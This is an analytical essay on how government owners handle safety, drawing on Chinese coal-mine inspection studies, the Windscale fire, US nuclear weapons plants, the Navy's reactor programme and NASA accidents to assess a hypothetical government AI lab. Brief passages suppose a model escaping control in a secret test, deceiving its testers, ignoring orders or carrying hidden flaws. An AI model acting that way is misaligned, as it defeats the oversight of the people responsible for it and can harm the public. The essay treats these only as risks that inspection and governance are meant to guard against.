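Fisman and Wang also looked at news reports of major safety violations at companies that gained or lost a connection. In years without a death, the press reported violations at none of the connected companies and 4.6 percent of the others. In years with a death, the rate was about 16 percent for both groups. The first difference could be chance, since few companies had any reported violation, but it fits the idea that connections keep inspectors away only until there is an accident. Connected companies' shares also fell by more than 8 percent relative to other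 companies' in the 30 trading days after a fatal accident.

The executives suffered less. In 26 cases, a company lost its connection in the year after a fatal accident, and in 19 of those cases the departing executives found other senior jobs.

### When inspectors have something to lose

Fisman and Wang use a simple model to explain why an inspector would leave a dangerous company alone. Inspecting a company costs the inspector $a$, which is higher if the company has powerful friends. A company that skips safety measures has a fatal accident with probability $p$ in each of two periods. After an accident in the first period, it comes under enough scrutiny to behave in the second. The chance of an accident is therefore

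$$p+(1-p)p = p(2-p).$$

An accident costs the inspector $D$ in lost career prospects. If the company skips safety measures with probability $r$, inspecting it is worthwhile only when

$$r\,p(2-p)\,D \ge a.$$

Suppose that $p$ is 0.1 and $D$ is 10. An inspector who ignores a company that always skips safety measures then loses 1.9 on average. If the inspector would lose 2 by inspecting a connected company, the inspector never inspects it, and the company can always skip the measures. Doubling $D$ raises the expected loss to 3.8, and inspection then becomes worthwhile if the company skips the measures more than about half the time.

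Some Chinese provinces did raise $D$, with "no safety, no promotion" rules that blocked officials' careers if their area had too many deaths. Worker death rates then fell, mainly at connected companies, as the model predicts. But those companies remained more profitable than others and kept hiring former officials, which the model does not predict. Fisman and Wang found a likely reason. Connected companies started to receive fewer pollution fines, so they may have used their influence to avoid environmental rules instead.

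Holding officials responsible for accidents can also improve the reported figures more than it improves safety. From 2004, China's central government set limits on accidental deaths for each province, and officials could be denied promotion if a limit was exceeded. *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (Fisman and Wang, 2017) found a sharp break in reported deaths exactly at the limits, which suggests that officials manipulated the numbers. Deaths fell more in provinces that also gave city officials safety incentives, although this finding also depends on official figures. CECC's *Government Issues New Coal Mine Provisions as Mining Fatalities Increase* describes Chinese rules under which officials and staff of state firms could lose their jobs for hiding or misreporting a mine accident.

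Officials who fear blame may also become careful only when people are watching. *The impact of political cycle* (Nie, Jiang and Wang, 2013) uses monthly provincial data from 2000 to 2010 to study coal-mine accidents around the "two sessions", each province's annual political meetings. Accidents and deaths were significantly lower during the meetings, when local governments particularly wanted calm. The mines seem to have achieved this by producing less coal rather than by improving safety. The effect was stronger in provinces with more media exposure, and where the vice-governor in charge of safety might get another term.

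A politician in charge of an AI lab might likewise slow it down before an important date, such as an election, rather than rush out a model. She would be more likely to do this if she expected an accident to make bigger news than a launch. The slowdown would make the lab safer for a few weeks, but nobody would understand its models any better.

### Inspecting a government AI lab

The American and Chinese results are compatible if other factors matter more than ownership. The US gap between public and private facilities was small, while Chinese death rates differed severalfold with a mine's size and about twofold with its supervisor's local ties. A well-funded government AI lab could therefore be safer than a struggling private one. It would be most dangerous if the officials in charge of it were in a hurry and its inspectors answered to them.

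In the United States, the president could easily control both a federal AI lab and its inspector, because he appoints the heads of the agencies that would run the lab and of those that would probably inspect it. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Even with a separate inspector, the lab could ask the White House or Congress for an exemption, as the Tennessee Valley Authority did for its dam. The Clean Air Act allows the president to exempt federal facilities from many of its requirements if he decides that this is in the country's paramount interest. A government that thought it was in a race for AI could argue that avoiding almost any delay met that standard.

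Secrecy would hide accidents from inspectors as well as voters. Rescuers and families will know about a mine explosion, but if a model escaped control during a test at a classified lab, the staff might be the only people who knew. An inspector would need a security clearance, which the government could refuse or withdraw.

The rarity of serious AI accidents also weakens the incentive to inspect. If $p$ is 0.001 in Fisman and Wang's model, the chance of an accident over both periods is about 0.002. Even a lab that always skipped safety measures would then be worth inspecting only if an accident were at least 500 times as bad for the inspector as doing an inspection. Losing a career is a limited penalty, so the threat of dismissal may be too weak to motivate inspections when disasters are very rare, however terrible they are. Inspectors may also care about the disaster itself, which the model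 ignores. But a government would do better to punish missed inspections than to wait for accidents.

AI violations are also harder to define. An air inspector can measure tons of a pollutant against a legal limit, but experts disagree about how often a model may deceive its testers before it is too dangerous to release. A regulator could more easily check procedures, such as whether the lab ran the required tests, kept the results and reported failures on time. These duties resemble the monitoring rules that American public utilities broke 29 percent more often than private ones, so a government lab might neglect them even though an inspector could check them.

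State-owned facilities might follow security rules poorly too, even though governments care about security. The Cato Institute points out that the Federal Trade Commission can impose huge fines on companies for data breaches, while the federal government has lost enormous amounts of sensitive data to foreign powers with few consequences for the officials responsible. A rule requiring a government lab to guard its model's weights could be similarly hard to enforce.

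Teodoro and Konisky (2015), in *Environmental Regulation*, suggest several ways to make public agencies comply, including subsidies, different incentives for regulators and more openness about violations. For an AI lab, a subsidy could mean a separate budget for safety tests. Such a budget can disappear, as it did in the Chinese mines. After 1988, the state replaced its direct spending on mine safety with a charge on each ton of coal, part of which was supposed to pay for safety. This worked for several years, until the government gave state firms more freedom and lost track of the money. Someone outside an AI lab would need to check that managers had not spent its safety budget on training the next model.

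## Safety under military goals in state nuclear programmes

State nuclear programmes resemble a government AI lab more closely than coal mines or waterworks do. They combined new science with secrecy, foreign rivals and the risk of a very large accident, and their owners wanted weapons. Safety was poor at Britain's Windscale reactors and at the American plants that made nuclear bombs. The US Navy's aims were just as military, but it has run reactors since the 1950s without a known reactor accident that harmed the public.

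### Windscale and the British hydrogen bomb

Britain helped the United States build the first atomic bombs and then lost access to the work. The bill that became the McMahon Act of 1946 at first offered some exchange of scientific information with other countries, as Brown recounts in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, but the version President Harry Truman signed barred it. The British government decided to make its own bomb because it feared having to fight a war alone and losing its place among the great powers. William Penney, who led the bomb's design, saw an atomic bomb as a test that a first-class power had to pass. British leaders also hoped that a successful programme would persuade Washington to share its secrets again.

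Two reactors, known as piles, made plutonium at Windscale, on the coast of north-west England. Each was a huge block of graphite with uranium cartridges in horizontal channels. Air flowed through the block to cool it, then up a chimney about 400 feet high. The government chose air cooling partly for safety. According to *The legacy of Windscale Pile No. 1* (Hampshire, 2025), a water-cooled reactor that lost its water could have required a larger evacuation zone than Britain had room for.

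But with air cooling, a fire would send radioactive dust straight up the chimney. In 1947 Terence Price, a new recruit at the Harwell research laboratory, worked out the consequences and raised the problem with Leonard Owen, who chaired the design committee. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International quotes Owen's answer: "Don't be so silly lad." Price got his filters only because Harwell's director, Sir John Cockcroft, came back from a trip to the United States convinced that the piles needed them. The chimneys were well advanced by then, so the filters, which engineers called "Cockcroft's follies", had to go at the top.

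Windscale had no better safety veto than this. Price was right about the filters but had no power to require them, and the piles would have run without them if Cockcroft had not taken up his argument. No outside inspector could order a change. According to David Mosey, a Canadian nuclear safety specialist whom the magazine cites, the organization's safety officer, medical officer and radiation specialist had overlapping duties that nobody had clearly defined.

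The military timetable led to several risky changes inside the piles. Staff trimmed a million of the cartridges' cooling fins when Britain wanted plutonium for its first atomic bomb. The fins were aluminium, which absorbs neutrons, so trimming them raised output but reduced cooling. Lowry (2017) quotes the official historian, Lorna Arnold, who dates the trimming to 1950, well before the hydrogen-bomb drive that popular accounts often give as the reason.

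In July 1954 the British Cabinet decided to build a hydrogen bomb, and the scientists soon faced pressure to finish before a possible international test ban. They needed tritium, a form of hydrogen that makes a bomb more powerful, and had no time to build a new reactor for it. Windscale therefore loaded Pile No. 1 with cartridges of lithium-magnesium alloy, which produces tritium when neutrons hit the lithium, and added enriched uranium to keep the reaction going. Staff warned that the new materials burned easily, but their superiors overrode them. When the bomb's designers asked for far more tritium, Windscale put more of the alloy into each cartridge.

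The fire began during a Wigner release, a procedure that nobody fully understood. Neutrons knock the atoms in graphite out of place, and the displaced atoms store energy that can escape suddenly as heat. To prevent this, operators periodically warmed the graphite so that the energy came out gradually. They started a release on 7 October 1957 and heated the core again on 8 October, while parts of it were still getting hotter. The pile had too few instruments for the job because engineers had built it before they knew it would need Wigner releases. The only formal written guidance was a memo of fewer than a hundred words.

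On 10 October operators found uranium burning. The fans they had turned on to cool the core had been feeding the fire. Carbon dioxide did not put it out. The next morning Tom Tuohy, the deputy general manager, sent water into the core despite the risk of an explosion. He then switched off the fans, and the fire went out.

The filters caught most of the dust, but up to 1,800 terabecquerels of radioactive iodine escaped, according to the review *Airborne Radioiodine*, and the authorities destroyed about a month's milk from the surrounding farms. Studies up to 2020 found no statistically significant rise in thyroid cancer among the people most exposed. Calculations based on the size of the release suggest that it may eventually have caused about 100 cancer deaths. These findings are compatible because 100 deaths would be undetectable among the millions caused by other cancers.

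The lithium-magnesium cartridges that made tritium for the hydrogen bomb may not have started the fire. Penney's official inquiry concluded that the second heating had most likely burst a can of ordinary uranium fuel, but it could not rule out that one of the cartridges had failed first. Arnold, writing decades later with access to the secret papers, thought the precise cause was still unclear. The stronger criticism of the owner is that it kept a poorly instrumented reactor working hard, with a more flammable load than its designers had planned for, because stopping would have delayed a weapon.

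### What Macmillan told the public

Penney's committee finished its report on 26 October, a very bad time for Prime Minister Harold Macmillan. He had written to President Dwight Eisenhower on 10 October, the day operators found the fire, and had been in Washington from 23 to 25 October for talks that included the exchange of information on nuclear weapons, according to two State Department notes.

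The committee was not independent of the Atomic Energy Authority, the state body that ran Windscale, which had appointed it with Macmillan's approval. Hansard (1957), the official record of Parliament, lists the committee's members as the deputy director of Harwell, two professors from the Authority's panel of consultants, and Penney. Penney was also the customer for Windscale's plutonium. Yet the committee severely criticized technical and organizational failings, and Macmillan described its report as showing "scrupulous honesty, even ruthlessness".

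The Authority wanted to publish the whole report, but Macmillan refused. Richard Wakeford, a specialist in radiation protection, says in Davies (2017), *Journal marks 60th anniversary of the first serious nuclear accidents*, that Macmillan thought the failings described in the report could endanger nuclear cooperation with the United States, which resumed the following year. Macmillan also worried about public confidence in Britain's own nuclear programme.

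On 8 November Macmillan promised the House of Commons "the fullest possible information" and gave it a white paper with a less technical version of the report (Hansard, 1957). He called the Wigner release routine maintenance, although Windscale had done only seven before. His introduction to the white paper partly blamed errors of judgement by unnamed staff. Arnold contradicted this in her book (Times Higher Education, *No stranger to fall-out*). She concluded that the accident "had become inevitable" and that the staff had responded with great courage.

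In the same debate a Labour MP, Harold Davies, asked for an independent committee of scientists to investigate any future accident. Macmillan replied that nearly all the real experts already worked for the Authority in one way or another. He had a point, since even the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, which Britain set up in 1960 partly because of the fire, drew on the Authority's staff. Ronald Gausden, who had been in charge of the piles when the fire broke out, joined the inspectorate and later became its head. The law behind the inspectorate exempted the Authority's sites, so for many years the inspectors could not regulate them.

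Macmillan's choice fits the account of electoral blame given earlier, because he gained the American agreement within a year, while the full report stayed secret until 1988, two years after his death. The Authority still behaved better than a purely cynical account would predict. It told the public about the fire, paid farmers for their milk and never restarted either pile, though it could do without them because newer reactors were starting to make plutonium. The Soviet Union behaved much worse over an explosion at its Mayak weapons complex in the same autumn. Officials evacuated about 10,000 people but did not acknowledge the accident until 1989.

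### The American weapons complex

In the United States, the McMahon Act moved the nuclear programme from the army to a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, whose main business was making material for bombs. A 1954 law also required the commission both to encourage private companies to build nuclear power plants and to regulate the safety of those plants. Critics argued that the commission would be too lenient with an industry it was trying to create, and in 1974 Congress broke it up.

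The break-up solved only half of the problem, because only civilian reactors got an outside regulator, the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The weapons plants went to a research and development agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. Fehner and Holl, the department's own historians, trace its origins to both the energy crisis of the 1970s and the wartime Manhattan Project. The department inherited the Manhattan Project's plants and, for the most part, its habit of checking its own work, so the officials who needed plutonium for weapons were still responsible for overseeing safety at those plants.

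The plants had put output first from the beginning. Hanford, in Washington state, extracted plutonium by dissolving used uranium fuel in acid. Fuel loses most of its radioactive iodine if it stands for a few months, but in 1945 the army wanted bombs quickly, so Hanford processed fuel early. A federally funded reconstruction in the 1990s estimated that the site released about 700,000 curies of iodine-131 up to 1951, well over ten times the highest estimate for the Windscale fire. Most of it escaped during ordinary operation in 1945.

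Hanford's operators later released iodine on purpose. In the "Green Run" of December 1949, they processed fuel that had cooled for only about 16 days and let roughly 8,000 curies escape, so that the military could practise detecting Soviet plutonium plants from the air. The government did not consult or warn the people downwind, who learned about the release in 1986. Safety and national advantage were in real conflict, since the Soviet Union had tested its first bomb a few months earlier. But the experimenters could have taken the same risk with the public's safety for much less valuable information, and nobody outside would have known.

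Private companies operated the plants for the government, which set their targets and paid their fees. In 1989 the department was still giving some of them large bonuses despite serious safety and environmental problems. It had too few technically qualified staff to oversee the companies properly, and before 1985 its management had no comprehensive system for dealing with these problems. The contracts also shielded the companies from much of the cost if something went wrong, and a fine cannot deter a contractor that does not have to pay it.

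The public began to learn about contamination at US nuclear weapons plants in the late 1980s. Time reported that the uranium plant at Fernald, Ohio, had released thousands of tons of radioactive waste into the air and water over several decades, and quoted Congressman Mike Synar, who wanted a complete overhaul of the Energy Department's oversight. Rocky Flats, a plant about 15 miles from Denver that made the plutonium cores of bombs, had large plutonium fires in 1957 and 1969, and barrels of waste had leaked into its soil.

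On 6 June 1989, agents of the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency searched Rocky Flats, a weapons plant owned by another part of the federal government, for evidence of environmental crimes. Rockwell, the company that ran the plant, pleaded guilty in 1992 and paid $18.5 million. Prosecutors charged no officials. Outside enforcement was possible even at a secret weapons plant, but it came more than thirty years after the first big fire there, when the Cold War was nearly over and the country had less need for new bombs.

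James Watkins, who became energy secretary that year, was unusually frank about this. The Los Angeles Times' *Energy Nominee Tells Nuclear Goals* reported that in February he told senators the weapons programme had a "deeply embedded 35-year culture" that needed to change. He said that safety, health and environmental problems had built up to "intolerable levels" without the public knowing. He had little to lose by being frank, because he was about to run the organization and had not caused its failures. But he knew nuclear engineering, and he later had good access to the evidence.

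Watkins also said that the weapons plants had fallen behind nearly all other nuclear ventures, public and private, in learning from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station. The Tennessee Valley Authority's reactors belonged to the government too, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspected them. If Watkins was right, the weapons plants' main problem was their military product and lack of an outside regulator, rather than government ownership.

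Later in June 1989 Watkins announced a plan to replace what he called a failed system of protecting health and the environment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘New Course’ in Nuclear Safety Disclosed*. Gosling and Fehner's draft history for the department covers this ten-point plan and the "Tiger Teams" of inspectors he sent to the plants. The teams still worked for the department. By 1991 Watkins sounded more like an owner. In the Los Angeles Times' *James Watkins*, an interview, he said that the department had already dealt with every safety question about a new waste store in New Mexico, which opened in 1999, and that only "pure emotionalism" stood in the way of opening it in 1991.

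Taxpayers are still paying to clean up the weapons plants. As of May 2025, the department estimated that finishing the work at 15 sites would cost more than $500 billion, according to the American Nuclear Society's *DOE nuclear cleanup costs, schedule delays continue to rise, GAO says* (2026). The clean-up office's budget for that year was about $8.5 billion, and at that rate the work would take about sixty years. Hanford accounts for most of the cost. Tri-Cities Business News cites a separate departmental estimate of $364 billion to $589.4 billion for that site alone, with work continuing until 2086. The two estimates agree only if Hanford's cost is nearer the bottom of its range.

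These sums do not measure neglect directly, because making plutonium always leaves dangerous waste, modern standards are stricter than those of 1945, and some of the planned work may be needlessly expensive. The GAO, Congress's audit office, estimates that setting more of Hanford's waste in grout, a kind of cement, could save up to $210 billion. Still, the officials who chose to store the waste in underground tanks got their plutonium immediately and left later generations to pay for the cleanup.

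### Why the US Navy's reactors did better

The US Navy wanted reactors to build submarines that could stay underwater for months. Hyman Rickover, a naval engineer, ran the programme from the late 1940s until he retired in January 1982. His organization, now called Naval Reactors, built the first nuclear-powered submarine. American ships have since travelled more than 179 million miles on nuclear power. According to the Department of Energy's *Hyman Rickover and the Legacy of Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, none has had a reactor accident or a radioactive release that harmed people or the environment.

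The department shares responsibility for the programme, so it is judging its own work, and its wording allows for releases that it considers harmless. But it could hardly have hidden a serious reactor accident on a ship with a hundred or more crew for seventy years. The programme has not been perfectly clean on land, where the GAO reports that Naval Reactors had about $6.5 billion in clean-up liabilities at four sites in fiscal year 2025. That is a little over 1 percent of the estimate for the weapons complex, but the comparison makes the Navy's record look better than it is, because running reactors is much cleaner than extracting plutonium from their fuel.

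Rickover sometimes gave up performance to get a reactor he trusted. The submarine *Seawolf* went to sea in 1957 with a reactor cooled by liquid sodium. Sodium had military advantages, including a more compact and efficient power plant, but it burns on contact with air or water, and the system leaked and was hard to repair. Rickover had the reactor replaced with one cooled by ordinary water under pressure and used that type from then on. He was thinking of reliability as much as safety, and the two are hard to separate in a submarine.

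Rickover's long tenure is one likely reason for the good record, because he could expect to still be in charge when his mistakes came to light. Just after he left, President Ronald Reagan signed an order that gave future directors eight-year terms, and Congress later made it law. If a shortcut in a director's first year could cause an accident with equal chance in each of the next ten years, 80 percent of the danger falls within the director's own term, compared with 20 percent in the earlier example of a politician two years from an election. In the toy model of effort, with national advantage and harm both valued at 1, this difference alone would raise safety's share of the work from 17 to 44 percent.

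Rickover had technical authority as well as long tenure, which cannot be enough by itself, since some managers stay for decades and learn nothing. Yang stresses in *How Hyman Rickover Built the Nuclear Navy* that Rickover's office understood the technology well enough to supervise the companies and shipyards closely. Rickover personally interviewed every officer who applied to the programme. The Department of Energy (2025) explains that the law gives Naval Reactors "total responsibility" for the Navy's reactors from research to disposal, including safety and the choice and training of the people who run them. The department's weapons side, in contrast, often lacked the expertise to check the work of the contractors it depended on.

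Rickover could say no to admirals because he had support outside the Navy. He held posts in both the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission, so neither could easily overrule him. When the Navy was about to force him to retire in 1953, his allies in Congress saved his career. A director of a government AI lab might need similar protection to delay a model that the president wanted. But Congress protected Rickover largely because he was producing submarines, and the same protection would keep a bad director in office.

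Fear that an accident would end the nuclear programme may also have made the US Navy careful. American submarines visit foreign ports and dock near large cities, and a reactor accident might have closed those harbours to them. Nobody can know whether the programme would have survived one, but other programmes survived terrible accidents. The Soviet navy continued its programme after a reactor failure on the submarine *K-19* in 1961 gave eight sailors fatal doses of radiation within minutes or hours, and after an explosion during the refuelling of another submarine killed ten people in 1985. The US Navy also tightened its rules and kept building after it lost the nuclear submarine *Thresher* and all 129 people aboard in 1963, although the cause was probably flooding, not a release of radiation.

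The fear of cancellation therefore depends on whether outsiders can learn about an accident and respond. The Soviet government could keep its accidents secret, and no voter or port authority there could close the programme. The leaders of an American AI lab that operated in complete secrecy might have less to fear from an accident than Rickover did.

Naval Reactors designs reactors, directs the contractors that build them and sets its own safety rules, much as the Atomic Energy Commission did. This makes it a difficult case for the view that the remedy is simply to separate a technology's promoter from its regulator. Their safety records may differ because of who suffers when safety fails. The weapons plants could meet their targets while harming outsiders, since plutonium from Hanford worked just as well in a bomb however much iodine had drifted over nearby farms. The Navy mostly could not,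 because a reactor failure makes a submarine useless and endangers its crew.

Some AI dangers, like a failing submarine reactor, would interfere with the owner's military goals. A government lab would therefore have good military reasons to fix a model that ignores orders. Other dangers, like Hanford's iodine releases, need not interfere with those goals. A model could perform very well for its owner while helping someone else design a weapon, or while having a hidden flaw that would matter only years later. A military owner would probably be careful about the first kind of danger and careless about the second.

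Another reason to doubt that a lab could copy Rickover is that it would rarely have long experience with the model it was about to release. Rickover settled on one basic type of reactor and improved it over decades, with crews who trained on working prototypes ashore. A frontier lab in a race may replace its best model several times a year, though it could still copy his rules on staff and responsibility.

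### What a few famous cases can show

These cases cannot show how often military owners neglect safety, because the best-known programmes have unusual records. Windscale and Hanford are famous for their safety failures, and Naval Reactors for having so few. Programmes with average records attract few historians, and failures that were successfully concealed cannot be studied at all. There is also no private programme to compare them with. No private company made nuclear bombs on its own account, so nobody can say whether one would have leaked less iodine.

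Hanford is good evidence against the claim that a government lab would be safe because it had no shareholders, and the Navy is good evidence against the claim that a military lab could not be safe. The cases also record actual decisions, which statistics on violations do not. Macmillan received an honest report and suppressed most of it for a known reason, and the Green Run had a written military purpose. In both cases, the people who decided put national advantage ahead of safety or openness about safety, and they expected no immediate penalty.

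Comparing these programmes is more informative than studying any one alone. The US Army also had reactors, and in 1961 a small one exploded in Idaho, killing the three men working on it. The Army and the Navy served the same government and faced the same Cold War rival, so their different safety records make it likely that organization mattered a great deal. However, the Army's programme was smaller, and one accident may have been bad luck.

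### Do nuclear comparisons mislead?

American officials often describe AI in nuclear terms. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, notes that a congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for advanced AI in 2024, and that Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. She argues that such analogies are misdirecting policy. A nuclear weapon does its harm directly, on a president's order, whereas much of the harm from an AI model comes after a company has released it and strangers use it maliciously. She quotes two experts who see no nuclear equivalent to the public release of a powerful technology that anyone can use and improve.

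AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* objects for a related reason. AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, and rules made for a few rare materials and weapons do not suit something that hospitals, schools and shops all use. Both objections are strong against treaties or inspection agencies that copy the nuclear ones. An inspector can count warheads and weigh uranium, but might not detect the theft of a model's weights, because a thief could copy them and leave the original in place.

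Objections to comparing AI with nuclear weapons are weaker here, because the comparison is about how owners behave. Macmillan suppressed the Penney report because it threatened an agreement he wanted, and the same reasoning would have applied to a report about a dangerous AI model. The Department of Energy paid bonuses for output because output was easier to measure than safety, and an AI lab's owner would have the same problem. The technical difference is also smaller than it seems. Windscale's operators did not fully understand how their reactor behaved and had instruments in the wrong places, and researchers who test frontier models are often in a similar position.

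Gibbons's point about release limits how far the nuclear comparison applies to AI labs. Hanford's managers harmed people by handling waste carelessly, while their product stayed under guard. A government AI lab could run its facilities safely and still cause a disaster by releasing a model or giving it to an army that used it badly. Nuclear history offers little evidence about the decision to release, because no government ever made plutonium widely available to the public. But a lab that kept its best models secret for military use would resemble the weapons complex much more than OpenAI or Google does today.

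She does find one part of the analogy helpful. An American president can order a nuclear attack alone, and most Americans are uncomfortable with this. She argues that the heads of AI companies also make individual decisions that could eventually harm millions of people. Nationalizing their labs would not necessarily spread that power. Unless Congress gave someone else a veto, the decision to release or use a dangerous model would pass from a chief executive to the president.

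## Prestige, schedules and jobs in the US space programme

Unlike the American nuclear weapons plants, which operated in secret, NASA, the government's civilian space agency, worked in front of television cameras. Presidents funded its rockets largely to impress other countries, and members of Congress supported them partly for the jobs. NASA lost the crews of Apollo 1 in 1967, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, and investigators reconstructed each accident in detail. Readers can trace in their reports how a political promise became a schedule and then affected decisions about safety.

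### What Kennedy wanted from the Moon

In May 1961 President John F. Kennedy promised a landing on the Moon by the end of the decade. On 21 November 1962 he met NASA's leaders at the White House to discuss whether another $440 million would bring the landing forward from October to May 1967. In his recording of the meeting, transcribed in the John F. Kennedy Library's *Transcript of Presidential Meeting in the Cabinet Room of the White House*, Kennedy asks James Webb, the head of NASA, whether he thinks the Moon landing is the agency's top priority, and Webb replies, "No, sir, I do not."

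Kennedy thought reaching the Moon first had to come before NASA's other work. He said the Soviet Union had made space "a test of the system" and that being second to the Moon would be "like being second any time", while weather satellites and space science could wait six or nine months. He told James Webb, NASA's administrator, "I'm not that interested in space", and said only beating the Russians could justify spending so much while other programmes went short of money. He wanted the kind of visible lead discussed earlier.

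Webb wanted the United States to lead in space generally. Nobody yet knew whether people could live in weightlessness long enough to reach the Moon, so he did not want to stake NASA's reputation on a single goal. He also feared losing the support of scientists and industry. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, came closer to raising safety. He said they knew almost nothing about the Moon's surface, and that a landing based on guesses could end in a terrible disaster. Kennedy agreed that research the landing depended on should have the same priority as the landing itself.

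Kennedy acted more moderately than he spoke. According to NASA's *Background and Analysis*, he neither added the money nor ordered NASA to speed up. In *James E. Webb's Letter to President Kennedy of 30 November 1962* (reprinted in Seamans 2005), Webb explained that taking the money from NASA's other work would mean cancelling its planetary flights and its weather and communications satellites. But Webb had also told Kennedy that a crash programme would probably not save much time. Kennedy's decision therefore does not show how much he would have spent if more money could have secured a substantial lead.

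Some of the pressure for speed came from people guessing what the president wanted. Webb told Kennedy that after the president's tour of NASA's sites, managers had concluded that "The President wants to move" and asked contractors how fast they could go if money were no limit. The contractors had their own reasons to go fast. McDonnell, which was building the Gemini capsule, had spare engineers from a fighter programme and wanted to spend $25 million a month, but NASA had allowed $16 million. Boeing offered to put 7,000 people on a rocket stage that NASA had planned to staff with 3,900.

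NASA notes that the Soviet Union had not committed to a Moon landing at the time. By September 1963 Kennedy was having doubts. In a recording that the John F. Kennedy Library released in 2011, he tells Webb that without a military use the programme would "look like a stunt". That month he proposed a joint mission with the Soviet Union. The Soviets showed little interest, and the US kept his deadline after he died.

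Prestige can also sustain a product that has few customers. Eight days after the White House meeting, Britain and France signed a treaty to build Concorde. Only 14 of the aircraft entered airline service, all with the two countries' national airlines.

### The Apollo 1 fire

In 1963 George Mueller, NASA's new head of human spaceflight, calculated that at its current pace the agency might not land on the Moon until 1971. To save time, he cut the number of planned uncrewed test flights of the Saturn V rocket from six to three, and NASA flew only two. Each flight now tested the whole rocket at once, so the cut was not necessarily reckless. But two engines shut down early on the second flight, in April 1968, and the next Saturn V carried three astronauts around the Moon.

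The fire happened before any Saturn V had flown. On 27 January 1967 Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing a launch in an Apollo capsule full of pure oxygen, in which materials burn much faster than in air. A fire started, probably from an electrical fault. The hatch took at least 90 seconds to remove, and because it opened inwards, the rising pressure held it shut. All three men died from breathing toxic gases. The first firemen arrived about nine minutes after the fire began.

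The Apollo 204 Review Board's *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations* called the test conditions "extremely hazardous", although nobody had classified the test as hazardous beforehand. The Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968) blamed overconfidence. NASA had used pure oxygen safely in its two earlier capsules and overlooked the danger even though it had commissioned research on oxygen fires. It chose the slow hatch deliberately because it feared that a quick-opening one might open by accident in space.

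The work showed signs of haste. The contractor had delivered the capsule with 113 significant engineering changes still to make, and staff received a 209-page revision of the test procedure the evening before the test, though the board concluded that the late revision had not contributed to the fire. Webb gave stronger evidence when he told the Senate committee that the redesigned capsule used some knowledge gained since the fire and some that NASA already had but "could not incorporate without major change in the whole schedule". His example of the improvements was the removal of combustible material.

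After the fire, NASA changed the schedule. It strictly limited what could burn inside the capsule, designed a quick-opening hatch and set up a flight safety office independent of the people running the flights. It also promised not to fly a crew until the astronauts were completely satisfied. The first crewed flight, planned for February 1967, took off in October 1968, almost 20 months late, and the programme's estimated cost rose by $472 million, or about 2 percent. The Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences approved of the delay and said safety should come first "even at the expense of target dates". Two of its members, Edward Brooke and Charles Percy, added that missing Kennedy's deadline would in no way be a disaster.

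A state programme pursuing prestige therefore gave up more than a year for safety. But the capsule's redesign may have delayed the landing very little, because the lunar module, the craft that would take astronauts down to the surface, was not ready for a landing until summer 1969. NASA met the deadline with five months to spare, and nobody can know what it would have done if a safe capsule had needed until 1971.

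The senators who oversaw NASA had also learned that they could watch its launches on television, like anyone else, but could not see its internal warnings. In late 1965 Apollo's director, Samuel Phillips, had written a severe critique of North American Aviation, the company building the capsule, and NASA had not told Congress. When Senator Walter Mondale asked about it a month after the fire, NASA officials said they knew of no such report. Congress eventually got a copy from an unofficial source. Brooke and Percy worried that without the fire, these problems might never have come to light.

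### Challenger and the promise of routine flights

NASA promoted its next major project, the reusable space shuttle, as a cheap and routine way into space. President Ronald Reagan made this official policy on 4 July 1982. Flights would be cheap only if there were many of them, so by 1985 NASA was planning for 24 a year by 1990. It flew nine in 1985, and even those strained its staff and equipment, according to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*.

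Keeping up the flight rate used time and money that could have gone to safety. NASA cut $83 million from a $285 million budget for spare parts, so technicians took 45 parts from other shuttles to get Challenger ready. Some contract staff worked 72 hours a week or more. The flights were so close together that NASA held its main safety review for Challenger while the previous shuttle was still in orbit. Engineers later inspected that shuttle's boosters and found damage to the O-rings, the rubber seals in the joints, but too late for the review.

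Politicians added to the strain by taking seats on shuttle flights. NASA gave late places on two flights to Senator Jake Garn and Congressman Bill Nelson. It moved Gregory Jarvis, an engineer from the satellite maker Hughes, to Challenger to make room for Nelson. Leonard Nicholson, a shuttle manager, told the Rogers Commission that his staff had complained about late changes, but that the political advantages outweighed their objections. The changes took staff time away from more important checks, though they did not cause the accident.

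The night before Challenger's launch on 28 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit because cold could stop the O-rings from sealing. Managers at NASA's Marshall centre objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. The next day, hot gas burned through a booster joint and Challenger broke apart, killing all seven people aboard. The Rogers Commission found that nobody had thought to invite NASA's safety staff to the discussion. The agency's chief engineer, who was responsible for safety, had one employee who spent a quarter of his time on the shuttle's safety and reliability and another who spent a tenth.

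The commission questioned under oath everyone who had an important part in the decision and found that nobody outside NASA had pressed them to launch. The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) found that the drive for 24 flights a year had directly contributed to unsafe launches, and that Congress and the administration had helped create the pressure. Both findings can be right, because NASA had been working towards the promised flight rate for years and did not need a politician to intervene that night to feel pressure to launch.

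The two inquiries disagreed more about why NASA ignored the damaged seals. The commission stressed poor communication, since the people who approved the launch did not know about the engineers' objections. The House Committee on Science and Technology replied that information about the joints had reached every level of management over several years. NASA had kept flying while it worked through a 27-month repair plan, and nobody had suggested grounding the shuttles. If the House committee was right, an AI lab could report every warning to its owner and still release the model.

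### Columbia and the space station deadline

The end of the Cold War removed the main political reason for sending Americans into space, but NASA kept its ambitions. In *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the shuttle's budget had lost 40 percent of its purchasing power over a decade. Apollo had been rushed because of national rivalry, but that rivalry had also led to funding for its engineers. Without the rivalry, the shuttle still had a demanding schedule and far less money, much like the Chinese state mines after they lost their subsidies.

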